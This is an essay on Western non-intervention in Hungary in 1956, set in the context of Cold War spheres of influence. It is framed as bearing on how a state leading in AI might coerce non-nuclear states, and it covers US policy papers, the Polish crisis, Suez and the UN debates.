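# Hungary 1956 and Czechoslovakia 1968: tacitly conceded spheres of influence, and what they suggest about an AI leader

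## Spheres of influence and the division of Europe after 1945

In November 1956 the Soviet army crushed a revolution in Hungary, and in August 1968 the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end the reforms of the Prague Spring. Both countries belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the military alliance that Moscow led, and neither had nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain did, as did France by 1968, and Western leaders had said for years that the peoples of Eastern Europe had a right to choose their own governments. Both times, Western governments protested and raised the matter at the United Nations but did not go to war.

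The usual explanation for Western inaction is that Hungary and Czechoslovakia lay inside a sphere of influence that the West had conceded to the Soviet Union, whatever Western leaders said in public. If that is right, the two cases bear on whether an AI leader could coerce non-nuclear states and meet no more resistance than Moscow did. An AI leader here means a state whose AI systems are far enough ahead of its rivals' to give it a large military, economic or intelligence advantage. Much depends on exactly what the West had conceded by 1956, and how.

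### Treaty, tacit understanding and uncontested force

A sphere of influence is a region in which one outside power limits the freedom of action of the states there and keeps rival powers out. *Understanding spheres of influence in international politics* (2019) treats this control and exclusion as practices that can occur inside an empire, a hegemonic order or an alliance. On that view, the Warsaw Pact could be both an alliance and a Soviet sphere, and whether it was a sphere depends on how Moscow behaved towards the members.

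Such a sphere can rest on a treaty. In 1907 Britain and Russia signed a convention that divided Persia into a Russian zone, a British zone and a neutral strip between them. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union divided Eastern Europe in a secret protocol. The parties to such an agreement know what they have promised, and each can accuse the other of breaking it.

A sphere can also rest on a tacit understanding, in which each power comes to expect that the other will leave its region alone, and acts on that expectation. Or a power may hold a region with its troops while its rivals judge, case by case, that forcing them out would be too difficult or dangerous. Such uncontested force requires no shared expectation, and the rivals might well act if it became easier or safer to do so.

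Tacit understanding and uncontested force look the same from outside, because in both cases one power invades and the other does not intervene. Evidence that could distinguish them has to come from what leaders said in private, what signals they sent beforehand, or what they did when they could have intervened with little risk or effort. The term "tacit concession" leaves the question open. It means a rival's consistent failure to contest a sphere by force, without any agreement or public recognition of it.

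In *Unspoken Rules and Superpower Dominance* (1983), the political scientist Paul Keal made the fullest case that the superpowers had a real understanding about spheres of influence. *Beyond the Pejorative* (Hast, 2012), a history of the concept, sets out his reasoning. Keal looked at interventions in Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Cuba and the Dominican Republic, and at the other superpower's inaction each time. From these he inferred an understanding that grew out of "perceived common interests" and that the two sides reached through "unilateral acts or the conspicuous absence of certain acts".

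Neither government admitted to such an understanding, and Keal (1983) explained why in *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence*. American officials could not acknowledge a sphere because the idea conflicts with the sovereign equality of states. Soviet officials could not do so because it would have set the Soviet Union against the other socialist states, whose common cause it claimed to serve. Both sides had reason to deny an understanding whether or not it existed, so the denials prove little. Keal put the case in the past tense, however, writing that a decade earlier one could argue "with some confidence" that the understanding existed.

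Keal pointed out that Washington, with its own presence in Europe, could have contested Soviet control there, whereas Moscow had no way to oppose American action in Latin America. American passivity is therefore better evidence of a concession than Soviet passivity, because the United States could have acted. But only a comparison across several cases can settle whether Washington held back because of an understanding or because it feared a war.

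Hedley Bull, a theorist of international order whom Hast also discusses, accepted that the superpowers followed tacit rules but denied that either gave the other a "free hand", since each kept up contacts and interests in the other's sphere. That is true in Bull's broad sense of the term, but a narrower sense matters more to a country facing invasion. In this sense, a power has a free hand if it can coerce a target state without a rival power using force to stop it, even if the rival responds with protests, broadcasts and sanctions.

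### How the line arose

By his own later account, Winston Churchill wrote down shares of influence in Eastern Europe on half a sheet of paper in Moscow on 9 October 1944 and pushed it across the table to Joseph Stalin, who ticked it. This was the nearest thing to a written division of the region. The Soviet Union was to have 90 per cent in Romania and 75 per cent in Bulgaria, and Britain was to have 90 per cent in Greece. Yugoslavia and Hungary were to be split fifty-fifty. The foreign ministers, Anthony Eden and Vyacheslav Molotov, bargained over the next two days and raised the Soviet share to 80 per cent in both Hungary and Bulgaria. Nobody defined what a percentage of influence meant. The list did not include Poland or Czechoslovakia.

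Franklin Roosevelt was not party to the bargain and had told Stalin beforehand that he regarded the talks as preliminary to a meeting of all three leaders. Part of the bargain still held, and Stalin did not protest when British troops fought the communist-led resistance in Athens that December.

At Yalta in February 1945, the three leaders signed the Declaration on Liberated Europe, which was at odds with a division into spheres of influence. They promised to help the freed countries form representative interim governments and hold free elections as soon as possible. The declaration's only means of enforcement was a promise to consult. Hungary did hold a free election in November 1945, in which the Smallholders' Party won 57 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17, but within three years or so the Communists had taken full control. In Poland, the Communists falsified the election of January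 1947. For years afterwards, American officials cited the Yalta text as proof that Moscow had broken its word, although the conference is often remembered for giving Eastern Europe away.

The position of the Red Army decided how Europe was divided. *United States Policy Toward The Soviet Satellites In Eastern Europe* (1953), a draft policy paper of the US National Security Council known as NSC 174, observed that Soviet force, or the threat of it, had put every communist regime in the region in power except those of Yugoslavia and Albania. It put Soviet strength in the satellite states and the Soviet zone of Austria in April 1953 at 538,000 army personnel, 24,000 security troops and 2,400 aircraft. It listed East Germany, Poland, Hungary and Romania as having sizeable Soviet forces. Czechoslovakia was not on the list, so in 1968 Moscow had to send an army in from outside.

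The American response developed between 1945 and 1949. On Keal's reading, as Hast reports it, the United States at first declined to recognise a Soviet sphere but did nothing in practice to oppose one. This changed on 12 March 1947, when President Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey, a policy that became known as the Truman Doctrine. Keal took the speech to mean that the United States would resist any extension of Soviet influence beyond its existing limits but was resigned to it within them. This is an inference, since Truman said nothing of the kind about Eastern Europe, but it fits what followed. The West did not intervene when Moscow kept Poland and Czechoslovakia out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of economic aid to Europe, or when it backed a communist coup in Prague in February 1948.

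In 1949 the National Security Council's *United States Policy Toward the Soviet Satellite States in Eastern Europe*, or NSC 58/2, drew the line dividing Europe from Lübeck on the Baltic to Trieste on the Adriatic and credited the West with having checked the Soviet advance there "at least for the time being". NSC 58/2 also set the goal of reducing and eventually eliminating Soviet influence east of that line, so from the start American planners intended to hold the line without accepting it.

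Two alliances then hardened the division of Europe. Twelve states founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in April 1949 and agreed, under Article 5 of its treaty, to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. West Germany joined in May 1955. Days later the Soviet Union and seven other states signed the Warsaw Pact. According to the National Security Council (1956), the pact "institutionalized and extended" Moscow's existing control over Eastern European forces.

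Austria was the exception, and it shows that the line could move when both sides wanted it to. The four powers that had occupied the country since 1945 restored its independence in the State Treaty of 15 May 1955. Austria had to become neutral in return. The treaty did not mention neutrality, but Austrian leaders had promised it to Moscow in April, and the Austrian parliament made it law on 26 October, after the last occupying troops had left.

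The peace treaties of 1947 let Soviet troops stay in Hungary and Romania to guard the supply routes to the Soviet zone in Austria. The State Treaty would end that zone, and with it this justification for the troops' presence. The Warsaw Pact, signed the day before the State Treaty, offered a new one. American planners concluded in 1956 that the withdrawal from Austria had affected the Soviet military position in Europe "little, if at all".

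### Which states the American guarantee covered

West of the line, NATO members also lived under extended deterrence, a nuclear power's threat to fight for another state, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This works only if the attacker believes the threat, and an attacker might doubt it because a president who fights for Hamburg or Oslo puts American cities at risk. Guarantors therefore try to make it hard for themselves to stand aside. They sign a treaty, station soldiers on the ally's territory so that an invader must kill some of them in the first hours, and publicly stake their reputation on the promise. The United States did all of this in Western Europe, and from the mid-1950s it kept nuclear weapons there as well.

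It did none of this for any state in Eastern Europe. The phrase "non-nuclear state" therefore hides an important difference. Norway, Italy and West Germany, like Hungary and Czechoslovakia, had no nuclear weapons of their own, but they had an ally that had committed itself to fight for them.

A country may help another even if it has not promised to. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, described an American defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, but when North Korea invaded in June, Truman sent troops. So the lack of a guarantee in Eastern Europe made Western intervention unlikely but not impossible, and Soviet leaders could not be certain whether the United States would intervene.

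### Was the line settled?

Csaba Békés, a Hungarian historian who has worked in the archives opened since the 1970s, argues in *Cold War, Détente and the 1956 Hungarian Revolution* (2002) that the status quo of 1945 determined the fate of East-Central Europe until communism fell. In his account, both superpowers kept to it as a tacit agreement that no official document recorded, and it came to work as "an automatic rule of thumb". He divides Cold War crises into real and apparent ones. The real ones, such as those over Berlin in 1948 and 1958–61, Korea and Cuba, set the interests of the two blocs against each other and could have led to war. He classes the East German rising of 1953, Poland and Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980–81 as grave crises within the Soviet bloc, but only apparent ones between East and West.

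Békés's scheme is persuasive as a description, and O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) likewise hold that the stability of Cold War Europe relied on separate spheres managed by the United States and the Soviet Union. As an explanation, however, the scheme risks being circular. Békés calls a crisis "apparent" if it posed no real threat to the interests of the opposing bloc, and one of the main signs that Hungary posed no such threat to the West is that the West did not intervene.

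His documents help to break the circle, though they are stronger evidence about Britain than about the United States. In May 1953 Churchill, prime minister again, told the House of Commons that he accepted the Soviet Union's claim to a security zone in East-Central Europe. Eden, his successor, prepared a plan for the Geneva summit of July 1955 that would in effect have confirmed the existing line in the rest of Europe in return for German reunification. The West German government vetoed it, and the Americans could not accept such a concession even in principle. Before the same summit, according to an editorial note in the U.S. Department of State's published records, President Eisenhower approved a paper that listed the "retraction of Soviet power from Central and Eastern Europe" among American objectives. The United States tolerated the line while refusing to recognise it, which is a less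 settled kind of concession than Békés's wording suggests.

### Liberation in 1952, gradual change in 1956

American public statements are the main difficulty for the view that both sides considered the division of Europe settled. In the 1952 presidential campaign, the Republicans condemned the containment of Soviet power as "negative, futile and immoral" because it abandoned the peoples already under Soviet rule. Their candidate, Dwight Eisenhower, and his future secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, promised liberation instead, a policy also known as rollback. Békés points out that Eisenhower meant liberation by peaceful means, which amounted to words and at most political pressure, but some listeners in Budapest and Warsaw probably missed that qualification.

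The first test came within five months of the inauguration. On 16 June 1953 building workers in East Berlin struck against a rise in their production quotas. By the next day strikes and demonstrations had spread to hundreds of towns across East Germany, and protesters were demanding free elections. The Soviet authorities declared a state of emergency and sent in tanks. Historians have documented at least 55 deaths. The Western powers had garrisons a few streets away in West Berlin but did not use them. They protested, and the United States paid for food parcels that East Germans could collect in West Berlin.

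Few cases could have made intervention physically easier or politically more in keeping with the new language. But a clash in East Berlin would also have brought American and Soviet soldiers into direct contact at once, so we cannot tell from this case whether Washington respected a line or simply feared the consequences of crossing it. Either way, Moscow saw that Soviet troops had put down a rising inside the sphere and that no one had used force to stop them.

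American planners recorded the lessons they drew from the rising in NSC 174, which they drafted that December. The rising had shown that the satellite regimes depended on nearby Soviet troops and that their own armed forces were unreliable. But Soviet control had not weakened appreciably, and the planners saw no way to detach a major satellite "except by Soviet acquiescence or by war". Since they then recommended means "short of military force", the liberation of a country like Hungary would depend on Moscow's consent. The planners still wanted to exploit any future disturbances like those of 1953. They also wanted to keep up the hopes of the satellite peoples without inciting "premature revolt" or making any commitment on the nature or timing of American action, which was a hard distinction to maintain in radio broadcasts.

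According to History News Network's *Eisenhower Concluded Neither U.S. Military Operations Nor Popular Uprisings Were Feasible*, a summary of a Defense Department history, Eisenhower had ruled out military intervention in Eastern Europe early in his administration because he feared war with the Soviet Union. CIA director Allen Dulles doubted that popular uprisings were possible at all, saying that people did not revolt "in the face of tanks, artillery and tear gas".

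In July 1956, three months before the Hungarian revolution, the administration replaced NSC 174 with a new paper, NSC 5608/1. There was by then a little more reason for hope. Stalin was dead, his successor Nikita Khrushchev had denounced him, and Moscow had made peace with Tito, the Yugoslav communist who had broken with Stalin in 1948 and kept his country independent. Even so, the National Security Council's draft described Soviet domination as "firm", with "little immediate prospect of basic change". A draft annex in the National Security Council (1956) papers called for "encouraging evolutionary change". The practical aim, as Békés summarises it, was to assist national communist governments as a first step, because there was no chance of restoring full independence soon.

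The Council discussed the draft on 12 July. Censors have cut parts of the published record (National Security Council, 1956), and most of what remains is an argument about surplus food. The planners wanted to ask Congress for more freedom in economic dealings with the satellites. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey thought Congress would never agree, and Defence Secretary Charles Wilson objected that American food would strengthen the regimes by raising living standards. The members struck out the request and adopted the paper, and Eisenhower approved it on 18 July. Vice President Richard Nixon took a harder line than most. According to the Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the Cold War*, he and some others spoke of welcoming even violent protests that failed, but the Council's directives played down such views, which had no discernible effect.

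Historians disagree about how much of this was new. Unredacted's *CIA Tries to Roll Back History of Eisenhower's Rollback Doctrine* (2017) stresses that Washington kept encouraging unrest in the satellites from NSC 58/2 in 1949 to NSC 5608 in 1956. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, by the historian Ronald Landa, describes a shift, under way since 1952, from promoting revolution to seeking gradual change on the Yugoslav model. The policy papers partly support both views. The long-range aim of ending Soviet domination never changed, but NSC 58/2 already favoured communist regimes that broke with Moscow, as Tito's had, and the warning against premature revolt was in place by 1953. Landa's companion study, *Almost Successful Recipe* (2012), quotes James Conant, the American high commissioner in Germany, as saying in 1953 that the aim was to "keep the pot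 simmering" without bringing it to the boil. That seems a fair description of the whole period. The sharper break was between the campaign language of 1952 and every later policy paper.

Dulles eventually said as much in public, in a television interview in October 1956, days before fighting broke out in Budapest. A questioner recalled that the United States had not responded in 1953 and asked whether the same would happen in Poland, where a new leadership was defying Moscow. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study records that Dulles did not think the United States would send its forces into Poland or East Germany in such a case. He said that doing so would bring on a full-scale world war, and that the people trying to win their independence would probably be wiped out.

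## Hungary 1956: what Washington considered and why it ruled out force

When Dulles gave that interview, on 21 October 1956, the crisis in Poland had begun to ease. Khrushchev and other Soviet leaders had flown into Warsaw unannounced on 19 October to confront Władysław Gomułka, a formerly imprisoned communist who had just returned to the party leadership. Soviet units were advancing on the city as they argued. Gomułka demanded that the troops halt, and Khrushchev agreed, partly because he feared the Poles would fight and partly because Gomułka promised to keep Poland a loyal ally.

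American officials followed this mostly through the newspapers. Ronald Landa's study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense records that the State Department lost contact with its Warsaw embassy and could not reach it by telephone until late on 20 October. That evening Robert Murphy, one of the department's senior officials, called in the Polish ambassador and asked whether the reported Soviet tank movements were an internal or an international affair. Murphy would have ended the conversation if the ambassador had answered "internal". Dulles conceded in the television interview that the Warsaw Pact perhaps gave Moscow a technical right to move troops into Poland. Both men seem to have thought the pact gave Soviet forces some legal cover, at least while the host government did not object.

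Gomułka's success strengthened the American preference for standing back. A member of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff argued that provoking a Soviet intervention carried "very sizable risks", whereas the United States could make smaller gains "at virtually no risk". By 24 October, most of the five Soviet divisions gathered on the Polish-East German border had gone home. The next day, the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) attributed Moscow's restraint partly to its reluctance to discredit its own campaign against Stalin's methods, but added that the fighting in Hungary might already have weakened that reluctance.

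The fighting had begun on 23 October, when a student march in Budapest in sympathy with the Poles grew into a mass demonstration. Imre Nagy, a former prime minister once expelled from the party, returned to office, and the government asked the Soviet forces stationed in Hungary to restore order. Over the next week Nagy conceded one popular demand after another and brought other parties into the government. On 29 October Soviet troops began to leave Budapest. On 1 November Nagy withdrew Hungary from the Warsaw Pact and declared it neutral. The Soviet army attacked the capital before dawn on 4 November and broke most of the resistance within days. It installed a government under János Kádár, which later executed Nagy.

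Estimates of the toll vary. One tabulation that Landa cites gives 2,000 Hungarians killed, 17,000 wounded, 13,000 imprisoned or deported and 229 executed. Another source he cites gives 26,000 imprisoned and up to 600 executed. Wikipedia's *Hungarian Revolution of 1956* gives 3,000 civilian deaths. More than 700 Soviet soldiers died. Nearly 200,000 people fled the country, about one Hungarian in fifty.

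### Eisenhower's fear of a cornered Soviet leadership

Washington knew little more about Budapest than it had about Warsaw. The American legation there depended on a leased land line because the Hungarian government would not let it run a radio transmitter. (The FBI had refused the Hungarian legation in Washington the same right.) The line went dead within hours of the first shooting. The State Department then relied heavily on press reports and Budapest radio until 29 October, when two of the legation's staff carried copies of the unsent cables to Vienna.

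The National Security Council met on the morning of 26 October, according to the State Department's *The Polish Crisis and the Hungarian Rebellion, October 20–November 3, 1956*. Neither Poland nor Hungary was on the agenda, but Allen Dulles raised both countries in his intelligence briefing. He called the Hungarian revolt the most serious threat yet to Soviet control of the satellites.

Eisenhower worried about what Soviet leaders might do if they thought they were losing control of their empire. He recalled that Hitler had fought on when defeat was certain and had pulled Europe down with him. The Kremlin might also resort to extreme measures, and even start a global war. On this reasoning, the danger rose as the revolution succeeded, because Soviet leaders would become more desperate. Landa thinks Eisenhower worried more about the risk of war than his colleagues did, and may have overestimated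 Soviet desperation.

Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, shared this worry but suggested telling Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that freedom in the satellites would not lead the West to make any warlike move. Eisenhower saw little point in this because he doubted that Soviet leaders really feared a Western attack. He also did not take up Stassen's suggestion of a special meeting on the crisis. He wanted the departments to analyse the situation first, and he set them no deadline before the next regular meeting on 1 November. After the meeting he told Allen Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to be unusually watchful, and the Pentagon took precautionary alert measures.

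The Council had made no decision, so the nearest thing to an American policy was a paper that Richard Davis of the Policy Planning Staff wrote on 28 October and Dulles approved the next day. Davis argued that any American intervention, alone or with other countries, would set off a major crisis with the Soviet Union and possibly a general war. He proposed working through the UN to discourage further Soviet intervention while assuring Moscow that the United States did not see Hungary as a potential ally and recognised "legitimate Soviet security interests" in its relations with the region. That phrase comes closer to accepting a Soviet sphere than anything in the policy papers of 1953 or July 1956. But Davis also wanted a study of ways to bring about a Soviet military withdrawal, so he was not conceding that Soviet troops should stay in Hungary.

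### What American analysts thought Moscow would risk

On 30 October the American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate, the CIA's *Probable Developments in East Europe and Implications for Soviet Policy* (1956). The analysts thought that Soviet leaders probably recognised American superiority in nuclear air power and had probably concluded that even a surprise attack on the United States would bring unacceptable damage in return. Moscow was therefore unlikely to raise the risk of general war deliberately in response to American action short of open military intervention or obvious preparation for it.

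The analysts were more worried about an accidental war. Soviet forces were on the move and on alert, and Soviet leaders distrusted American intentions, so a series of moves and countermoves might lead to a war that neither side wanted. The analysts thought this was most likely to start over East Germany, where the Soviet Union kept 22 line divisions, compared with two in Hungary.

By this estimate, Washington could have done a good deal for the Hungarians without giving Moscow a reason to choose war. The estimate supported caution about sending troops or doing anything near the German border much more than about diplomacy or secret aid. But it assumed that Soviet leaders would weigh costs sensibly, and Eisenhower did not share that assumption. On 1 November he told his speechwriter, Emmet Hughes, that Dulles expected the Soviets to adapt rationally to changed circumstances. Eisenhower said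 that he had more experience of the Soviets than Dulles did, and that, as with Hitler, one could not count on them to act rationally.

After the second Soviet attack, the agencies again concluded that Soviet military activity connected with Hungary did not point to hostilities outside the bloc and that Moscow still wished to avoid general war. Their judgement appeared in the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* of 6 November.

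The analysts also listed what they saw as the Soviet Union's minimum military needs in Eastern Europe: early warning along the satellites' borders, powerful forces in East Germany and secure supply lines to those forces. They expected Moscow to want to keep its troops in every satellite where it had them, "especially in Poland". So Hungary was probably less vital to Soviet defence than Poland or East Germany, which made a bargain over it conceivable. Even so, the analysts doubted that any Hungarian government could satisfy both Soviet security requirements and Hungarian national feeling. They could not say whether Moscow would send in enough troops to crush the revolt, but they noted that a Western quarrel over the Middle East might make Moscow feel freer to act.

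### The difficulty of reaching Hungary

Hungary had no border with a NATO country. Its neighbours were Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union, Romania, Yugoslavia and Austria. American troops in southern Germany could have reached it only by crossing Czechoslovakia, which belonged to the Warsaw Pact, or Austria, which had declared its neutrality a year earlier. Troops coming from Italy would have had to cross Austria or Yugoslavia. Soviet reinforcements could enter directly from Soviet territory or from Romania.

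Austria shared a border of about 160 miles with Hungary and was the obvious route for American troops, but its government tried hard to stay out of the conflict. On 31 October it took the military attachés of the four former occupying powers along the frontier to show them its measures against illegal crossings. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Vienna, told his staff to keep away from the border in case Soviet propagandists exploited their presence. Some armed émigrés may have crossed, but Landa concludes that any infiltration was very small. Sending American troops through Austria would have violated the neutrality that had persuaded Moscow to withdraw its own troops, and could have given Moscow grounds to send them back.

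Eisenhower later gave Hungary's location as one reason for not intervening. A government may leave a remote country to its rival simply because it has no good way of getting there, so Hungary is weaker evidence of a tacit concession than East Berlin in 1953, which Western garrisons could easily have reached.

### Arms, recognition, troop movements and nuclear strikes

Secret arms deliveries would have avoided the need to send an army. Insurgents came to the American legation several times to ask for weapons, above all anti-tank guns, and said they did not need American soldiers. One American who was in Budapest recalled that the United States had captured Soviet-made weapons from the Korean War stored in West Germany, which would have helped hide the source of the aid. Allen Dulles was open to bold measures, and on 27 October he cabled Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, that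 he did not believe "undue caution" should hinder them.

The idea of arming the rebels never reached top officials for a decision. Assistants on the Planning Board, the committee that drafted papers for the National Security Council, discussed covert help for the rebels and rejected it. The Council's special staff also considered it but noted that such matters traditionally lay outside the board's business. In a message that arrived on 2 November, the military attaché in Budapest asked the Pentagon what he should say if the Hungarian government inquired about arms. Pentagon officials consulted Jacob Beam, who chaired an interagency group on the Soviet bloc. Beam thought the Hungarians might misread any reply, so the Pentagon sent none. Arms might have prolonged the fighting but would hardly have changed its result, because Moscow could keep sending in divisions.

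On 31 October the Planning Board circulated a draft policy paper that raised the possibility of recognising the rebels. One course in the draft was to continue with public statements, pressure at the UN, and food and medical aid. The more aggressive course included open military support and recognition of a rebel government if one formed and held part of the country. It also included recognising the rebels as belligerents, which in international law would have made them a party to a war rather than rioters. The Council never discussed the paper, so no one rejected this course outright.

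Meanwhile the State Department hesitated even to deal normally with Nagy's government. Edward Wailes, the new American minister, reached Budapest on 2 November with orders not to present his credentials to Nagy. The department changed its mind the next day, but the new orders arrived too late to carry out before the Soviet attack. Recognition could not have stopped the attack, but it would have made it harder for Moscow to claim to be helping Hungary's lawful authorities.

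The Planning Board assistants also turned down a proposal to redeploy American forces as a warning to Moscow. After the attack of 4 November, the Pentagon's office of international security affairs suggested a version of this idea, a practice alert by the US Seventh Army in southern Germany. The office thought the alert would signal concern without provoking a Soviet reaction. Landa found no evidence that Gordon Gray, the assistant secretary of defence who received the suggestion, acted on it. According to press reports, officials had not approved earlier ideas for deterring an attack, such as conspicuous movements by the Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force.

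The most extreme proposal came from Robert Amory, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, once it was clear that Soviet reinforcements were entering Hungary. Amory recalled years later that he had wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum to leave Hungary alone. He also wanted to cut the rail and road links into the country with a limited nuclear strike on the city of Lvov and on mountain passes in Ruthenia and western Romania. Lvov and Ruthenia were Soviet territory, so the strike would have hit the Soviet Union itself. Allen Dulles told him to take the idea to Robert Bowie, the head of the Policy Planning Staff, and it apparently went no further.

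On the eve of the Soviet attack, the London *Observer* quoted an unnamed American official as saying that the Council had discussed tactical atomic strikes on Russian supply lines. Landa thinks the official was probably Amory. Thirty years later, Amory conceded that the plan must seem like lunacy, but said he had believed the United States would never again have such a nuclear advantage. His colleagues had the same intelligence about the nuclear balance but did not think it made such a strike worth the risk.

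### Stassen's plan for a neutral Hungary

On the afternoon of 26 October, Stassen tried again to persuade Eisenhower to offer Moscow an assurance. He wrote that Soviet leaders might expect a free Hungary to join NATO, which they would see as a serious threat to their security. He proposed telling them that the United States would accept an independent Hungary outside the alliance, on the Austrian model. Gehler describes Austria's bid for neutrality as a test of whether staying out of alliances would get Soviet troops to leave.

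Stassen put the idea to Dulles the same day and suggested passing it on through diplomats or Tito. Dulles recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1956) that he objected because the Russians could make the contact public, which would lead the Hungarian revolutionaries to think Washington was dealing with Moscow behind their backs. He was also unsure whether the United States should commit the satellites to Austrian-style neutrality. Stassen later recalled Dulles also telling him that he could not propose talks because the revolution was moving in a direction that suited American policy.

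Dulles did take up one part of the proposal. In a speech in Dallas on 27 October he said that the United States did not regard Poland and Hungary as potential military allies, and he had Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, repeat this to Soviet leaders. Dulles asked for nothing in return for this assurance and offered no plan for a neutral Hungary.

Stassen then added a third course to the Planning Board's draft. The United States would seek the complete withdrawal of Soviet forces and a broadly based Hungarian government tied to neither East nor West. He also asked the Council to consider whether Washington should offer to consult NATO about withdrawing some American forces from Western Europe if the Soviet Union left Hungary.

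The Joint Chiefs strongly opposed Stassen's recommendations. They feared that an offer of partial withdrawal would lead to a Soviet campaign to get all American forces out of Europe. They also thought the offer might be unnecessary, because the Hungarians seemed close to getting the Soviet troops out by themselves. Staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense advised Wilson to oppose the recommendations too.

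The Chiefs objected even to the assurance Dulles had given in Dallas. They believed it would weaken American influence over whatever government emerged in Budapest and might later put the United States at a military disadvantage. Their objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that both superpowers considered Hungary's place in the Soviet sphere settled, because officers who believed that would have had no reason to keep open the possibility of Hungary as an ally.

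An informal group in the American embassy in Vienna also wanted to offer a withdrawal from Italy in exchange for a Soviet withdrawal from Hungary. Thompson did not oppose the idea but apparently never sent it to Washington. The journalist Chalmers Roberts heard that officials were discussing offers to close American bases in Spain or Britain. On 3 November, at Bohlen's suggestion, someone at the State Department drafted a letter from Eisenhower to Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, asking him to withdraw. The letter offered no concession, and Landa found no sign that it ever reached the White House.

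### How Suez pushed Hungary off the agenda

Israel had invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, which issued an ultimatum the next day and then attacked Egypt too. Britain and France wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal, which the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised in July. The three countries hid the plan from Washington, so Eisenhower found his two main allies starting a war in the same week that he wanted their support over Hungary.

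According to the State Department, the Council's next meeting was at 9 a.m. on 1 November, and its main topic was to be policy towards Poland and Hungary. Shortly beforehand, Dulles telephoned Eisenhower and told him the subject was now academic, since the situation had "pretty much taken care of itself". Eisenhower agreed to deal only with the Middle East. Hungary came up only in Allen Dulles's opening briefing, when he called events there a miracle that contradicted everything the administration had believed about popular revolts against modern weapons. No one commented, and the Council put off the Planning Board's paper.

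This mistake was understandable given the evidence Washington had at the time. Soviet troops had left central Budapest, and on 31 October Moscow had published a declaration offering to negotiate about its forces in Hungary. But the Soviet leadership had already reversed its policy that morning. According to the notes of the CPSU CC Presidium (1956), the party's ruling body, Khrushchev told his colleagues that they should not withdraw and should take the initiative in restoring order. Washington set Hungary aside as nearly solved on 1 November, the day after Moscow decided to crush the revolution. News of fresh Soviet troops and of Nagy's declaration of neutrality reached the White House that afternoon.

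### NATO leaves the matter to the United Nations

The European allies did not want to go further than the Americans. In late September, NATO's international staff had circulated a paper arguing that members were "not prepared to use force to liberate" the satellites and so should not encourage futile rebellions. NATO's *Summary Record of a meeting of the Council* (1956) shows that the allied ambassadors met in Paris on the morning of 24 October, hours after fighting started in Budapest. They discussed Poland and the region in general, but not the overnight events, and commissioned three more papers.

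At a special meeting on 27 October, Alberico Casardi, NATO's assistant secretary general for political affairs, advised the ambassadors to leave Moscow unsure whether NATO would intervene. He argued that if NATO ruled out intervention, hard-liners could say they had "carte blanche" for repression, but that hinting at it would put Soviet prestige at stake and make withdrawal harder. He also suggested offering to guarantee a neutral Hungary, much as Stassen wanted. The ambassadors judged the offer premature and agreed that the alliance should take no action and leave the question to the UN. The American, British and French representatives led the way in ruling out military help. When the Council discussed Hungary on 31 October, it considered only how far ahead of the December ministers' meeting Casardi should submit his next paper.

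The allies had reason to see revolts in Eastern Europe as a threat to themselves as well as to Moscow. A NATO working paper written after the uprisings warned that such revolts might bring Soviet forces into action close to NATO territory and endanger the alliance. Eisenhower highly valued Western European unity. Suez was already straining it, and acting alone in Hungary would have strained it badly.

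The United States at first pressed harder at the UN than its allies did. Dulles worried that people would say the administration had been "caught napping" when the great moment came. The British Foreign Office feared that a Security Council debate would encourage the Hungarians to "needless self-slaughter" and make the Soviets harsher. Britain and France also worried that a UN committee of inquiry would set an awkward precedent for Britain in Cyprus and France in Algeria. Both governments dropped their objections after Dulles appealed to them personally. On 28 October the Security Council voted 9–1 to put Hungary on its agenda, with the Soviet Union against and Yugoslavia abstaining.

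After the attack on Egypt the roles changed. Britain and France now wanted the Hungarian question sent to the UN General Assembly, and Washington did not. Britain and France had vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion of Egypt, so that issue moved to the Assembly under a procedure that allows an emergency session when a veto blocks the Council. A Soviet veto on Hungary would have sent that question there too, where it would have competed with Suez for attention. On 2 November Dulles told Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, to keep Hungary on the Council's agenda but to oppose submitting any resolution. He said it was a "mockery" for Britain and France to denounce the Soviet Union while they were bombing Egypt.

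The Security Council met again on the afternoon of 3 November. Lodge introduced a resolution but did not seek a vote on it. The Hungarian representative reported that Soviet and Hungarian officers had met to discuss a withdrawal and would meet again that night. Lodge then voted with the Soviet and Yugoslav representatives, among others, against reconvening the next day. The motion to reconvene would have carried without his vote against it, but the Council adjourned until Monday, 5 November. In Budapest, KGB officers walked into the resumed talks and arrested the Hungarian negotiators.

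Critics have faulted Lodge for that vote ever since. It deserves criticism for what it showed about American priorities, but it did the Hungarians little practical harm. The attack began at about 4 a.m. in Budapest, 10 p.m. on 3 November in New York, so a meeting the next day would have come too late. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a resolution put to a vote earlier.

The UN Security Council met again in emergency session before dawn on 4 November (*754th Meeting*, 1956). The Soviet representative vetoed a resolution calling on Moscow to withdraw its forces, and the question went to the General Assembly. That afternoon, by 50 votes to 8 with 15 abstentions, the Assembly adopted an American resolution that called for a Soviet withdrawal and for UN observers to go to Hungary. At the White House, Eisenhower and his advisers decided against sending a UN armed force. The Kádár government refused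 the observers on 12 November, saying the trouble was a domestic matter.

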